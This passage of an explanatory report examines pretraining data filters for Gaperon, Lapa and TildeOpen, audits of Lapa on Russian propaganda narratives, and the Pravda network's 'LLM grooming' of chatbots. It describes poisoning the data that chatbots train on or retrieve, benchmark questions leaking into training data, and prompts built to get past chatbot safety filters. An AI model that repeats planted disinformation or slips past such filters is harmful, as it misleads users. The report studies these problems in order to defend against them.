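| Medium | 203 | 5,219 | 623 |
| High | 32 | 531 | 1,930 |

The scorer gave the same label as its teacher, Llama, on 81% of pages, and it mixed up high and low on only 1.1%. Of the pages the scorer labelled high, Llama had labelled 73% high, 24% medium and 3% low. These counts imply an average F1 of about 77% over the three labels, slightly above the reported figure. The figures measure agreement with Llama, and nobody checked the labels against human ratings or known facts.

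Scoring 6.5 billion English documents took about 2,800 GPU-hours, or 430 per billion documents, close to the estimate for a FineWeb-Edu scorer. The scorer used only the first 512 tokens of each document, so errors or false claims after that point could not affect the score.

Pages labelled high contained 1.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion English tokens. Godey and colleagues narrowed this to the top 10% of all documents by score, which contained 651 billion tokens, or about 14% of the total. The selected documents were therefore longer than average, whereas the top group in GermanWeb had shorter pages. One reason may be that Gaperon's instructions include depth as a criterion, while a single error makes a page a bad example for GermanWeb's grammar scorers, and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

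### What happened to the writing and the benchmark scores

In a preliminary test, Godey and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 50 billion tokens from a different source: the unfiltered English pages, the pages labelled high, the top 10%, or FineWeb-Edu. The models trained on the top 10% and on FineWeb-Edu had the strongest results on five benchmarks, and the final Gaperon models were trained on both sources.

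To test the finished models' writing, the researchers gave them the openings of children's stories, French financial news, French book summaries and recent scientific abstracts. Llama 3.3 70B then rated the continuations for grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style, and picked the best one. It clearly preferred Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model to similar models on both kinds of French text, and rated it above OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 on scientific abstracts.

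These results are weak evidence that the filter improved the writing. The judge and the filter's teacher are closely related Llama models and may favor similar writing. Gaperon also trained on a large share of French text, which would improve its French even without the filter. Godey and colleagues did not train a full-sized model on unfiltered text for comparison.

Gaperon did less well on benchmarks:

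| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | MMLU | HellaSwag | English average | French average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 8B | 4 | 52.0 | 72.7 | 68.1 | 65.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 62.8 | 81.7 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 4 | 57.3 | 78.4 | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 65.3 | 81.0 | 76.6 | 65.7 |

Godey and colleagues think the main reason is that they selected for linguistic quality, while filters such as FineWeb-Edu's favour the subjects and styles found in benchmarks. They also list training choices that might have hurt the scores, such as adding instructions with answers early in training and storing the model's values at low precision. They doubt these choices mattered much but lacked the compute to test them at full scale.

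In their preliminary test, the top 10% did about as well as FineWeb-Edu, which casts some doubt on the main explanation. But the test was short and did not include MMLU, so a difference might have appeared later or on other benchmarks.

Another possible reason is that benchmark questions leaked into other models' training data. To see how filters treat these questions, Godey and colleagues hid 35 of them, with answers, among 99,965 FineWeb pages and scored them all. DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in the top 5% of pages. Keeping only those pages would make the leaked questions about 20 times as common in the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's scorer also ranked many of the questions highly, but Gaperon's did not rank them especially highly. Godey and colleagues suggest this is because they did not ask for exercises or teaching material in their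 instructions.

A search for exact copies found 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which includes text selected by DCLM's classifier, compared with 1% for its predecessor. OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on those questions than on the rest. Without that advantage, its overall score would be about 1.5 points lower (0.24 × 6.2), but it leads Gaperon by 11 points. Gaperon also scored 6.5 points higher on the same questions, so they may be easier, or some may have leaked into its data too. Exact copies therefore seem to explain little of the gap, although the search would have missed reworded questions.

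The researchers also deliberately trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter model on benchmark test questions, which raised its MMLU score to 64.9 and its English average to 74.0. When they increased the share of test questions in the last stage of training to 50%, Llama rated the model's stories about half a point lower out of 5 for coherence, style and originality, but almost the same for grammar.

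### What a grammar score can catch

A grammar score is most useful against text that no careful person wrote or checked, such as strings of unrelated words from a spam generator. But a narrow grammar rule can miss some of this text. For example, LanguageTool's agreement rule may not flag a list of keywords, because the list has no articles or verbs.

Bad text extraction can also produce broken sentences. *Sauerkraut, Not Burgers*, Hartel and Dürr's article about Aleph Alpha's later work on German data, shows a research project's web page after extraction, with menu items, an address and an English summary run together with the German text. A grammar scorer could reject such a page for its broken sentences, but that would also remove the good paragraphs about the project.

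Filters also target poor translations. Burns and colleagues found many errors in machine translations from English into German and warned against training on large amounts of such text without checking it. But grammar is becoming a less reliable sign of poor translation, as Hartel and Dürr found that language models' translations are mostly grammatical but can still sound wrong. For example, a model may translate "Drive safe!" literally as "Fahre sicher!", where a German speaker would say "Komm gut an!"

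### Whose writing it penalises

Grammar scores depend on which form of a language counts as correct. In an extreme case, a filter designed for one language is applied to another. Hartel and Dürr found that Gopher's rule about common English words rejected more than 87% of the German pages that reached it, compared with 0.6% when the rule used a list of German words. A dialect that shares most of its words with the standard language would pass this rule but could still fail a grammar test.

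Many African Americans speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. The "be" in "He be driving" means that he drives regularly, and speakers may also leave out "is", as in "He at home". A scorer trained only on standard English could treat both as mistakes.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how 16 language, toxicity and quality filters treat African American Language. They used a classifier to find web pages likely to contain it, and compared the filters' scores for those pages with their scores for pages likely to contain mainstream white English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages likely to contain African American Language. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

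The same classifier labelled 0.18% of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and about 0.03% in FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu selects documents from FineWeb for educational value, which cut the share to 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's.

These figures are uncertain because the classifier was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. Three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample from another corpus, C4, and found recognisable features of the language in only 23% of the texts that the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which there is good reason to filter out. Spam may therefore explain some of the difference in scores.

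Deas and colleagues also scored tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of real conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters rated the transcripts highest, and 12 rated tweets above lyrics, so the type of text affects scores as well as the dialect. The study does not measure the penalty for dialect itself, which would require the same content in both forms of English, or show how much of the difference comes from grammar, because the filters also respond to topic, vocabulary and format.

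The examples of a dialect that survive filtering can also be misleading. Annotators judged that 51% of the texts in filtered C4 with features of African American Language were probably not written by native speakers. Most of these looked machine-written, and some of the rest came from companies' social media accounts.

GermanWeb's instructions directly penalise informal language. The top language mark is only for very formal, objective German, and strongly colloquial or mixed language gets a 2. Because the lowest mark determines the page's score, a well-informed, perfectly spelt forum post in strongly colloquial German can score no more than 2. Pages that scored 1 or 2 were the bad examples for the fastText scorer. Gaperon's instructions leave more room for informal writing because their criterion is whether the language suits its audience.

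Second-language writers are especially likely to fail a test that allows no errors. In *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (2023), annotators marked 1,598 corrections in a sample of 500 sentences from essays by learners of German. That is more than three per sentence, though not all of them concern agreement. Almost any full essay at that level would contain at least one agreement error and so count as a bad example for GermanWeb's grammar scorers, even if its facts were right.

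For its Common Crawl part, GermanWeb drops pages that average fewer than ten words per line, which can remove poetry even before grammar scoring. A German sonnet would nearly always be dropped, because its lines usually have only ten or eleven syllables and therefore rarely reach ten words.

False positives are especially damaging when good text is scarce. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose first training stage repeated the top tenth of one German web corpus 8.4 times, well beyond the roughly four passes that do little harm.

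### Why fluent falsehood passes

A false date in the comet article would not affect its grammar score. GermanWeb's synthetic text is some indirect evidence that better wording can raise a text's score without changing its claims. Burns and colleagues used a model to rewrite the pages and told it to keep the facts and add no new ones. Under the 2025 scoring rules, 22.1% of the rewritten texts reached the top quality group, compared with 16.5% of FineWeb2 pages, and 13.4% fell into the bottom group, compared with 33.8%. The researchers did not track individual pages or check facts. False claims could have survived the rewriting, as they could have in Nemotron-CC's rewritten pages.

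A grammar filter can still reduce the share of false pages if they are worse written than true ones. Suppose a scorer accepts 66% of pages without grammatical errors and 33% of pages with them, roughly as GermanWeb's BERT scorer does. If 50% of true pages and 40% of false pages have no errors, the scorer keeps about 50% of the true pages and 46% of the false ones. In the voting model of Mohri and colleagues, this gives *r* = 0.46 / 0.50, or about 0.93, so the filter helps slightly.

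If the false pages come from professional writers or a good language model, 60% of them might be free of errors. The filter would then keep 53% of them, and *r* would rise to 1.07, so false pages would make up a larger share of the corpus after filtering. A more accurate grammar scorer would raise *r* further. A perfect one would keep 60% of the false pages and 50% of the true ones, for an *r* of 1.2.

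Gaperon's score includes factual reliability, so in principle it could filter out false pages better than a pure grammar score. But a hoax that is clear, coherent, detailed and grammatical meets most of the other criteria. Because the teacher model gave only one label, a developer cannot set a separate threshold for accuracy. Neither project tested its scorers on matched true and false pages.

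## Lapa, which multiplies scores for education, grammar, truth and manipulation

Gaperon's scorer gives one label for grammar, clarity and factual reliability. The developers of Lapa, a Ukrainian language model from autumn 2025, trained separate scorers, and their demonstration code multiplies the scores. Lapa is the fullest public example of a filter that scores quality, grammar and disinformation separately, though its developers leave a lot unexplained. They write that their tests show the filtering works, but give no figures. In an independent audit, Lapa was more receptive to Russian disinformation than three related models, but the audit cannot show whether the filter made it more or less so.

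### What the Lapa team filtered

About 15 volunteers, mostly researchers at Ukrainian and Polish universities, built Lapa. According to Lapa LLM's model card, *lapa-v0.1.3-instruct*, they started from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They replaced 80,000 of its roughly 250,000 tokens with Ukrainian ones, so Ukrainian text takes about a third fewer tokens. They continued pretraining on new text, ending with material from Harvard's library, and finally trained the model to answer questions as a chatbot.

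Yuriy Paniv, who leads the project, estimated in dev.ua's November 2025 interview *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3* that processing data was 80% of the work. Scoring the text took a little over two months instead of the planned one month, even with 64 H100s.

Paniv gives two figures for the amount of new text, 35 billion and 37 billion tokens, and says Google originally trained Gemma on 6 trillion. The team therefore filtered less than 1% of the text used to train the finished model. Its filter could keep propaganda out of that share but could not remove anything Gemma had already learned.

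### Six scorers, three of them from English

Lapa LLM's Hugging Face page, *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets*, lists six scorers with 0.3 billion parameters each. Some entries in this table are inferred from the names.

| Published name | What it seems to measure | Likely source of its training labels |
|---|---|---|
| fineweb-nemotron-edu-score | Educational value | An English scorer |
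| fineweb-mixtral-edu-score | Educational value | An English scorer |
| fasttext-quality-score | Similarity to trusted text | An English scorer |
| gec-score-model | Grammar | Unknown |
| alignment-score-model | Truth | Fact-checks of propaganda |
| manipulative-score-model | Manipulation | Unknown |

The first three measure the content of a page. They appear to be Ukrainian versions of the three scorers in Nemotron-CC, including DCLM's fastText classifier.

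The team used 3 million Ukrainian documents to transfer these scorers from English. Lapa LLM's *Dataset Card for Lapa High Quality Pretraining Dataset* does not set out the procedure, but for each document the dataset holds the text, a translation and the three scores. This suggests the following steps:

1. Translate a Ukrainian document into English.
2. Run the English scorers on the translation.
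3. Train a new scorer to predict the results from the Ukrainian original.

If so, the educational scores derive indirectly from Mixtral's ratings of a sample of English pages. NVIDIA's scorer was trained to reproduce those ratings, and Lapa's scorer was trained to reproduce the NVIDIA scorer's ratings on machine translations. Each step can add errors, and the dataset card has no figures on how closely the Ukrainian scorers agree with the English ones.

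### How well quality scores carry over to other languages

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a similar transfer in *MuRating*. They compared 300,000 pairs of English texts using four existing quality raters, then had GPT-4o translate many of the pairs into 17 languages, including Russian but not Ukrainian. They assumed that the better text in a pair would still be better after translation. They also paired texts with their translations and trained the scorer to rate both versions equally, so that a page's language would not affect its score.

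When Chen and colleagues trained models on the top 10% of pages by this score, average accuracy on multilingual tests was 1.8 points higher than with rival methods. They used pairs of texts because translation can change a text's tone or phrasing, and so shift its score on a fixed scale, but is less likely to change which of two texts ranks higher. Lapa's content scorers seem to have learned from individual scores, which would make them more sensitive to changes introduced by translation.

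A scorer can also transfer between languages without translation. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained scorers to distinguish trusted text, such as exam questions and instructions, from random web pages. The scorers' input is a list of 768 numbers for each page, produced by XLM-R, the multilingual model that Gaperon also used. XLM-R gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, whatever their language.

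The researchers then trained models with one billion parameters on 103 billion tokens of filtered text. The single-language scorers followed the method from *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*.

| Filter | Average accuracy, Spanish | Average accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.35% | 40.24% |
| Scorer trained on that language only | 37.53% | 41.90% |
| Scorer trained on many languages | 38.55% | 42.36% |

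The multilingual scorer was also trained on more trusted text, so its lead may not come entirely from the other languages.

A scorer trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as a French scorer did, with a correlation of 0.88. The model trained on its selection had slightly higher average accuracy than the one trained on the French scorer's selection. Turki and colleagues cannot tell whether the scorer detects good content or only formatting that the trusted texts share across languages, such as the layout of a question with its answer. Selecting for either could raise benchmark scores, but formatting would do little to identify false pages.

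*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses a more direct method. Its researchers labelled some Romanian pages by hand and used them to test how well several language models could label pages. They chose Gemma 3 12B, which did very well for its size when given instructions in Romanian and made to reason step by step. They had it label more than a million Romanian pages, then trained a small scorer on the labels. Lapa was also built from Gemma 3 12B, so its team could have tried the same method in Ukrainian without the translations.

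These studies all cover educational value or general quality. A score for truth is harder to transfer, because many false claims are about local events and people, and a teacher model that works mainly in English may have little information about them. For disinformation, the Lapa team turned to Ukrainian fact-checkers.

### A classifier trained on propaganda and rebuttals

VoxCheck, the fact-checking project of VoxUkraine, gives the claims it checks labels such as "false", "manipulation" and "unfounded". In October 2025, for example, it gave the label "manipulation" to a story claiming that a former US official had admitted to an American coup in Ukraine in 2014.

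Paniv told dev.ua that the team took pairs of propaganda claims and counterarguments from VoxCheck and used other language models to generate more. Each narrative then had two answers, one based on facts and one from the propagandists' point of view. The team trained a classifier to estimate how true or false a text is and, according to Paniv, used it to remove all propaganda from the pretraining data. It also used the narratives and their factual answers in chat training. The project's page has a set of about 5,100 examples called "antipropaganda-safe", which may contain this material.

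Pairs suit this job because both answers are about the same narrative, so the classifier cannot separate them by topic and has to learn how a text treats the claim. That should help it keep articles that quote propaganda to refute it, which a list of suspicious words would filter out.

But the classifier may also have learned the wrong differences. If the factual answers tend to be calm and cautious and the propaganda answers indignant, it can tell them apart by tone. Short answers generated by a language model are also unlike most web pages. The narratives come from a fact-checker that concentrates on Ukraine, so the classifier probably learned little about detecting false medical claims or simple factual errors, such as a wrong date for a comet.

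The published classifier is probably "alignment-score-model", but the team does not confirm this in its model cards, on its release page or in the interview. Those sources also contain no accuracy figures, scales or lists of training data for the alignment scorer or the manipulation scorer. According to the model card, the team has disclosed its methods for detecting disinformation and propaganda. Lapa LLM's *lapa-llm/lapa-12b-pt model card*, which covers the model before chat training, lists the training dataset as "TBD".

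The demonstration code multiplies by the manipulation score, which makes sense only if a high score means little manipulation. The score's name suggests the opposite, and if the name is accurate, the formula gives manipulative pages higher combined scores.

"Manipulation" can also mean different things. VoxCheck uses it as a verdict on a claim. *Carousel of Emotions*, an analysis of Ukrainian Telegram channels by data journalists at Texty.org.ua, uses it for language that stirs up emotion and draws attention away from the evidence, and does not analyse what the posts claimed. A scorer using that definition would add information that a truth scorer lacks, but it would not detect falsehood, because it would pass a calm lie and might flag a furious but accurate report of a missile strike.

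The grammar scorer's name is easier to interpret, since "GEC" usually stands for grammatical error correction. For *UA-GEC*, a Ukrainian corpus for this task, professional proofreaders corrected 33,735 sentences by native and non-native writers. The Lapa team does not say whether it used the corpus.

### How the formula combines the scores

The team's demonstration code runs all six scorers on a text and computes

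score = median(*E*₁, *E*₂, *F*) × *A* × *M* × *G*,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two educational scores, *F* is the fastText-style score, and *A*, *M* and *G* are the scores for alignment, manipulation and grammar.

The median of the three content scores passes a threshold only if at least two of them do, so it would work like a majority vote if all three used the same scale. In Nemotron-CC, one passing score is enough.

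But the three scores may well use different scales, and Lapa's demonstration code does not convert them to ranks as NVIDIA did. If the Ukrainian versions kept the English scales (0 to 5 for education, 0 to 1 for fastText), the fastText score would usually be the lowest, and the median would be the lower of the two educational scores. The fastText score would affect the median only on pages with a very low educational score.

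The pages and scores in the next table are invented, on the assumption that educational scores run from 0 to 5, the others run from 0 to 1, and higher is always better.

| Page | *E*₁ | *E*₂ | *F* | Median | *A* | *M* | *G* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History lesson | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.04 |
| Local news report | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
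| Misspelt eyewitness account | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Polished propaganda essay | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

The propaganda essay has the best content and grammar scores but comes last only because of its alignment score of 0.1. If the alignment scorer missed the propaganda and gave it 0.7, the essay's combined score would be 1.20, more than twice that of the news report. Poor spelling similarly lowers the eyewitness account's score, although the account may be accurate and contain information that no other page has.

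When scores are multiplied, the ranking also depends on where each scale starts. Doubling every grammar score would leave the ranking unchanged, but adding 1 to every score would change it by shrinking the ratios between pages. A page with 0.9 for grammar gets three times the credit of a page with 0.3, but on a scale from 1 to 2 the same pages would have 1.9 and 1.3, a ratio of less than 1.5. Without knowing the scales, nobody outside the team can work out how much grammar counts compared with truth.

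Negative scores are a more serious problem. The code uses the scorers' raw outputs, which have no fixed limits. Suppose a page has a median of 3.0 and scores 0.9 for grammar, −0.5 for alignment and −0.4 for manipulation. The two negatives multiply to a positive, so the result is 0.54, just ahead of the local news report. If the page were less manipulative and scored +0.4 for manipulation, its result would fall to −0.54.

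The code also calculates a second version of each score, limited to between 0 and 5 and rounded to a whole number, but the formula does not use it. Rounding would create another problem, because a score of 0.4 would become 0 and make the whole product 0. A better fix would be to convert each raw output to a number between 0 and 1 with a logistic function before multiplying. It is unknown how often the scorers produce negative numbers on real pages, and the team may have handled them differently when it processed the full corpus.

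### Whether the formula split the released corpus

The team released its pretraining text in two parts, a "high-quality" one with 16.7 million documents and a "lower-quality" one with 34.2 million. The high-quality part is about 33% of the total, a much looser selection than DCLM's top 10%.

Neither the model cards nor the dataset card confirms that the team made this split with a threshold on the formula, though that would be an obvious way to do it. According to the dataset card, the 3 million documents used to transfer the content scorers are a random sample from both parts. If the two parts already existed then, the formula cannot have created them, because it depends on scorers the team had not yet trained. But the card may be using later names for documents that were still in a single pool, in which case the formula remains a good candidate.

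It is also unclear whether the team rejected the lower-quality documents or used them in an earlier stage of training. A rough calculation favours the second possibility. The sample is 26.2 gigabytes, or about 8,700 bytes per document, including the translation. Ukrainian letters take two bytes each and English letters one, so if the original and the translation are about equally long, the average document has about 2,900 characters.

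At that length, both parts together would hold 148 billion characters, or 4.2 for each of Paniv's 35 billion tokens, which is a normal ratio. The high-quality part alone would give only 1.4, unless its documents are about three times as long as the average. The 35 billion tokens therefore probably include much of the lower-quality part. But Paniv uses the figure for both the text the team scored and the text it added to Gemma, so the 35 billion may include documents that the filter later removed.

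### The team's tests and an independent audit

According to Lapa LLM's release page, tests on propaganda and disinformation questions show that its filtering is effective in both pretraining and chat training. Paniv told dev.ua that the tests had confirmed the model handles disinformation well. Neither account describes the questions or gives a score. If the questions resembled the VoxCheck narratives, a good result might mostly show that Lapa had memorized the answers during chat training.

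Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested Lapa independently. They compared four models with the same origin:

- Gemma 3 12B itself
- Lapa
- Saiga, a version adapted for Russian
- MamayLM, a version that the Bulgarian institute INSAIT adapted for Ukrainian.

Users of Lapathoniia, a Ukrainian alternative to ChatGPT, can choose between Lapa and MamayLM, according to thepublic.info's *The AI assistant Lapathoniia has been launched in Ukraine*.

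The audit tested four models on ten Russian narratives, including the claims that Ukrainians and Russians are "one people", that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, and that the killings in Bucha did not happen as reported. For each narrative, the models had to divide 100% between a factual position and the Russian one. The researchers asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two styles, which produced 240 results. In the analytical style, they told the model to act as a neutral historian, list and rank the arguments for each side, and then give its percentages. In the conversational style, they asked for about three sentences on each position before the percentages.

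These are the averages for the analytical prompts in Russian:

| Model | Adapted for | Average share given to the factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |

Lapa favoured the Russian position on six of the ten narratives. It gave the factual position only 30% on the claim that the United States organised Ukraine's 2014 revolution as a coup, a kind of claim that VoxCheck rebuts. It also gave the factual position 30% on the "Nazi regime" claim, compared with Saiga's 95%. Both models' answers included evidence against that claim, such as the weak election results of Ukraine's far right. Saiga's answer also called the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as legitimate points in a debate among historians.

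Lapa's average would still be low without this narrative, though Saiga's lead over it would shrink from 27.5 points to about 23. Lapa was also below the four-model average with analytical prompts in English, by 9.5 points, and in Ukrainian, by 12. The Ukrainian result is the most relevant because the filter worked on Ukrainian text. Lapa did better on the Bucha killings, where it gave the factual position at least 60% in every language and style.

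Lapa, a Ukrainian model, resisted Russian disinformation least, and Saiga, a Russian model, resisted it most. Kamińska and Klynina describe this as a paradox. But MamayLM, which is also Ukrainian, came within half a point of Saiga, so the result is better evidence about Lapa than about adapting models for Ukrainian.

The percentages are a rough measure of which position a model favors, because they can contradict the arguments in the same answer. In one Russian answer, Gemma concluded that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was much stronger, but gave that position 35%. With the conversational prompt, it gave 75%. If it had given 75% both times, its average in the table would be 74% instead of 70%. The researchers do not report how often such contradictions occur in Lapa's answers.

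Prompt style also made a large difference to other results. In Russian, MamayLM was 8.5 points above the four-model average with analytical prompts and slightly below it with conversational ones. The researchers ran every prompt five times with the randomness in the models' answers turned off, so the repeats gave the same percentages and could not show how sensitive the results are to wording. Testing several versions of each prompt would have been more informative.

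The result for Crimea also needs checking. With the analytical prompt in Russian, all four models gave the factual position exactly 75%. Kamińska and Klynina think this is because the models had read so much about Crimea's legal status. However, two of the models gave word-for-word identical answers, which would be surprising for answers of any length from separately trained models. A mistake in recording the answers could also explain the result.

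### Why the audit cannot isolate the filter

The audit is better evidence than the team's statement about how the finished model behaves, because it describes its questions and reports its results. But it does not test the filter, which would require comparing Lapa with a second model trained in the same way on text that had not gone through the disinformation scorers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out hazardous biology, made such a comparison by training one model on unfiltered text and others on filtered text, each on 550 billion tokens.

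Gemma cannot serve as the unfiltered version of Lapa, because the two models differ in too many other ways. Lapa uses a different set of tokens and was trained on billions of tokens of additional text. The Lapa team also did its own chat training, using its own data, much of it machine-translated, while Google did Gemma's. Any of these differences could have made Lapa worse at weighing arguments in Russian. For example, a model that is less certain in Russian might move towards 50% on difficult questions, although this would not explain the scores of 30%.

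Chat training makes the result even harder to interpret. The team trained Lapa to give factual answers to propaganda narratives, which should have raised its audit scores. The filter and the chat data may both have helped while something else in the training did more harm, or neither may have had much effect.

Kamińska and Klynina guess that Lapa's training text was mostly literary, cultural and everyday Ukrainian, with little political argument. They also suggest that Saiga learned from Russian journalists and historians who have spent years arguing against these narratives. They think that in Russian, Lapa may fall back on what Gemma had learned earlier. That is plausible, but Gemma itself scored 70%, so this would not by itself explain Lapa's 50.5%. The researchers do not name the version of Lapa they tested, which could matter because Lapa's team lists "alignment fixes" among the changes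 in version 0.1.3.

The filter could also have backfired if the alignment scorer gave low scores to many articles that quote and refute propaganda, as well as to the propaganda itself. In the voting model of Mohri and colleagues, the filter would do harm if it removed a larger fraction of the refutations than of the propaganda. Losing many refutations would also have left Lapa with few examples of how to answer propaganda. Researchers could check for this by running the published scorers on articles from Ukrainian fact-checkers and counting how many fall below a given threshold.

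A well-funded university group could also test the filter directly by training two copies of Gemma on 35 billion tokens each, one selected with the full formula and the other with only the content and grammar scores. After identical chat training, both models would answer the same questions in Ukrainian and Russian, with each question worded several ways. A third copy, without the propaganda answers in its chat training, would show how much of Lapa's resistance to disinformation comes from those answers.

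## TildeOpen, which removes propaganda by website and topic

TildeOpen is a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian language technology company Tilde. Tilde removed whole websites linked to propaganda from the training data and then, in Russian only, whole topics such as war and geopolitics. Unlike Lapa's classifier, which estimates how true each page is, this method doesn't assess individual pages, so it discards accurate ones along with false ones. Tilde did not test how the filter affected the model. Detectors that assess each page are more selective, but even a leading language model missed about 30% of the propaganda in a recent test.

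### Which websites and topics Tilde removed

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run of two trillion tokens, mostly from existing web corpora such as FineWeb2. The team examined the 300 most common web domains in each language and blocked unwanted ones, using public blocklists and its own. The lists cover sources of disinformation in every language, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. They also cover Russian state outlets whose content the EU has banned from distribution since March 2022, and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator.

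Bergmanis and colleagues say that complying with these bans is a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. The EU rules prohibit broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, but whether training a model on it counts as distribution is a separate legal question.

A blocklist takes little compute, and anyone can look up why a page was removed, but it only catches addresses that someone has already listed. After applying the lists, the team still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters. They used Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a method that identifies topics from which words tend to occur in the same documents.

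LDA treats a topic as a list of words with probabilities, and a document as a mixture of topics. The probability of finding word *w* in document *d* is the sum, over all topics *k*, of

P(topic *k* in document *d*) × P(word *w* in topic *k*).

The program adjusts both sets of probabilities until they fit the documents well. One topic might end up with high probabilities for "comet", "orbit" and "telescope", and another with high probabilities for "army", "front" and "missile". LDA does not name the topics, so a person has to read the most probable words and decide what each topic is about.

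Tilde dropped the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. TildeOpen's corpus includes 77.5 billion Russian tokens, so if the dropped documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, equivalent to 0.2% of the whole corpus.

LDA ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "Russia attacked Ukraine" from "Ukraine attacked Russia". It can identify pages about the war, but not which side they take. The filter therefore removes articles that refute propaganda along with the propaganda itself, and it probably keeps a false claim in the middle of a gardening page.

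### Why Tilde treated Russian differently

The team removed whole topics because Russian law suppresses opposing views on them. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison. A law from December 2022 also widened the ban on what the state calls LGBT propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian text on these subjects therefore tends to reflect a single, state-approved view, while people writing in the corpus's other languages can publish a range of views.

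The voting model of Mohri and colleagues shows how this filtering could help. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 Russian pages about an event, 300 of them accurate, and 1,000 pages in other languages, 800 of them accurate. Removing all the Russian pages raises the accurate share from 55% to 80% without checking any claims. This only works if the language model applies what it learns in one language to another. Otherwise it will have little information to use when someone asks about the event in Russian.

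The argument is weaker for Russian text from outside Russia. Exiled journalists and Russian speakers in Latvia can criticise the war, but the topic filter removes their articles about it too.

Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that such strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They ran no ablations because training the model once took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. They also did not evaluate the model for political bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda.

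TildeOpen's developers explain that no standard test of political bias exists for most of the model's languages, and that translating American tests would not work because stereotypes and political issues differ between countries. A test of Russian propaganda could instead adapt the questions from Kamińska and Klynina's audit of Lapa. Because TildeOpen has no chat training, the test could compare the probabilities the model assigns to factual and propagandist endings of the same sentence.

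### The Pravda network

The Pravda network was one of Tilde's main reasons for filtering. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. According to Bergmanis and colleagues, it has more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own stories, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). About 40 of the sites are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

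The network is large for a propaganda operation but small compared with the web. If Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot contained all 3.6 million of the network's articles from 2024, they would make up 0.17% of its pages. Deduplication would probably reduce that share, since much of the text is copied.

Blocking the network's domains is easy, but the same stories remain on the sites it copied them from unless those are blocked too. Links from trusted sites are another problem. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Pravda sites are cited on Wikipedia and in the notes that users attach to posts on X. If a developer built a filter like LLaMA's today, with pages cited by Wikipedia as its good examples, the filter could learn to treat Pravda pages as good unless a blocklist removed them first.

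### Do chatbots learn the claims or look them up?

A chatbot can repeat false claims that its underlying model learned in training or that it found in a live web search. Filtering the pretraining corpus affects only what the model learns in training.

Bergmanis and colleagues cite an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The audit, published as *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. NewsGuard describes the network as infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the claims through web search. The audit is therefore weak evidence that a pretraining filter is needed.

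A study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), disputes NewsGuard's findings. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers against the chatbots even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. The researchers ran each of 13 prompts 32 times, spread across ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

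All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, such as those about detailed claims of biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came in response to questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. They see little evidence that grooming had succeeded.

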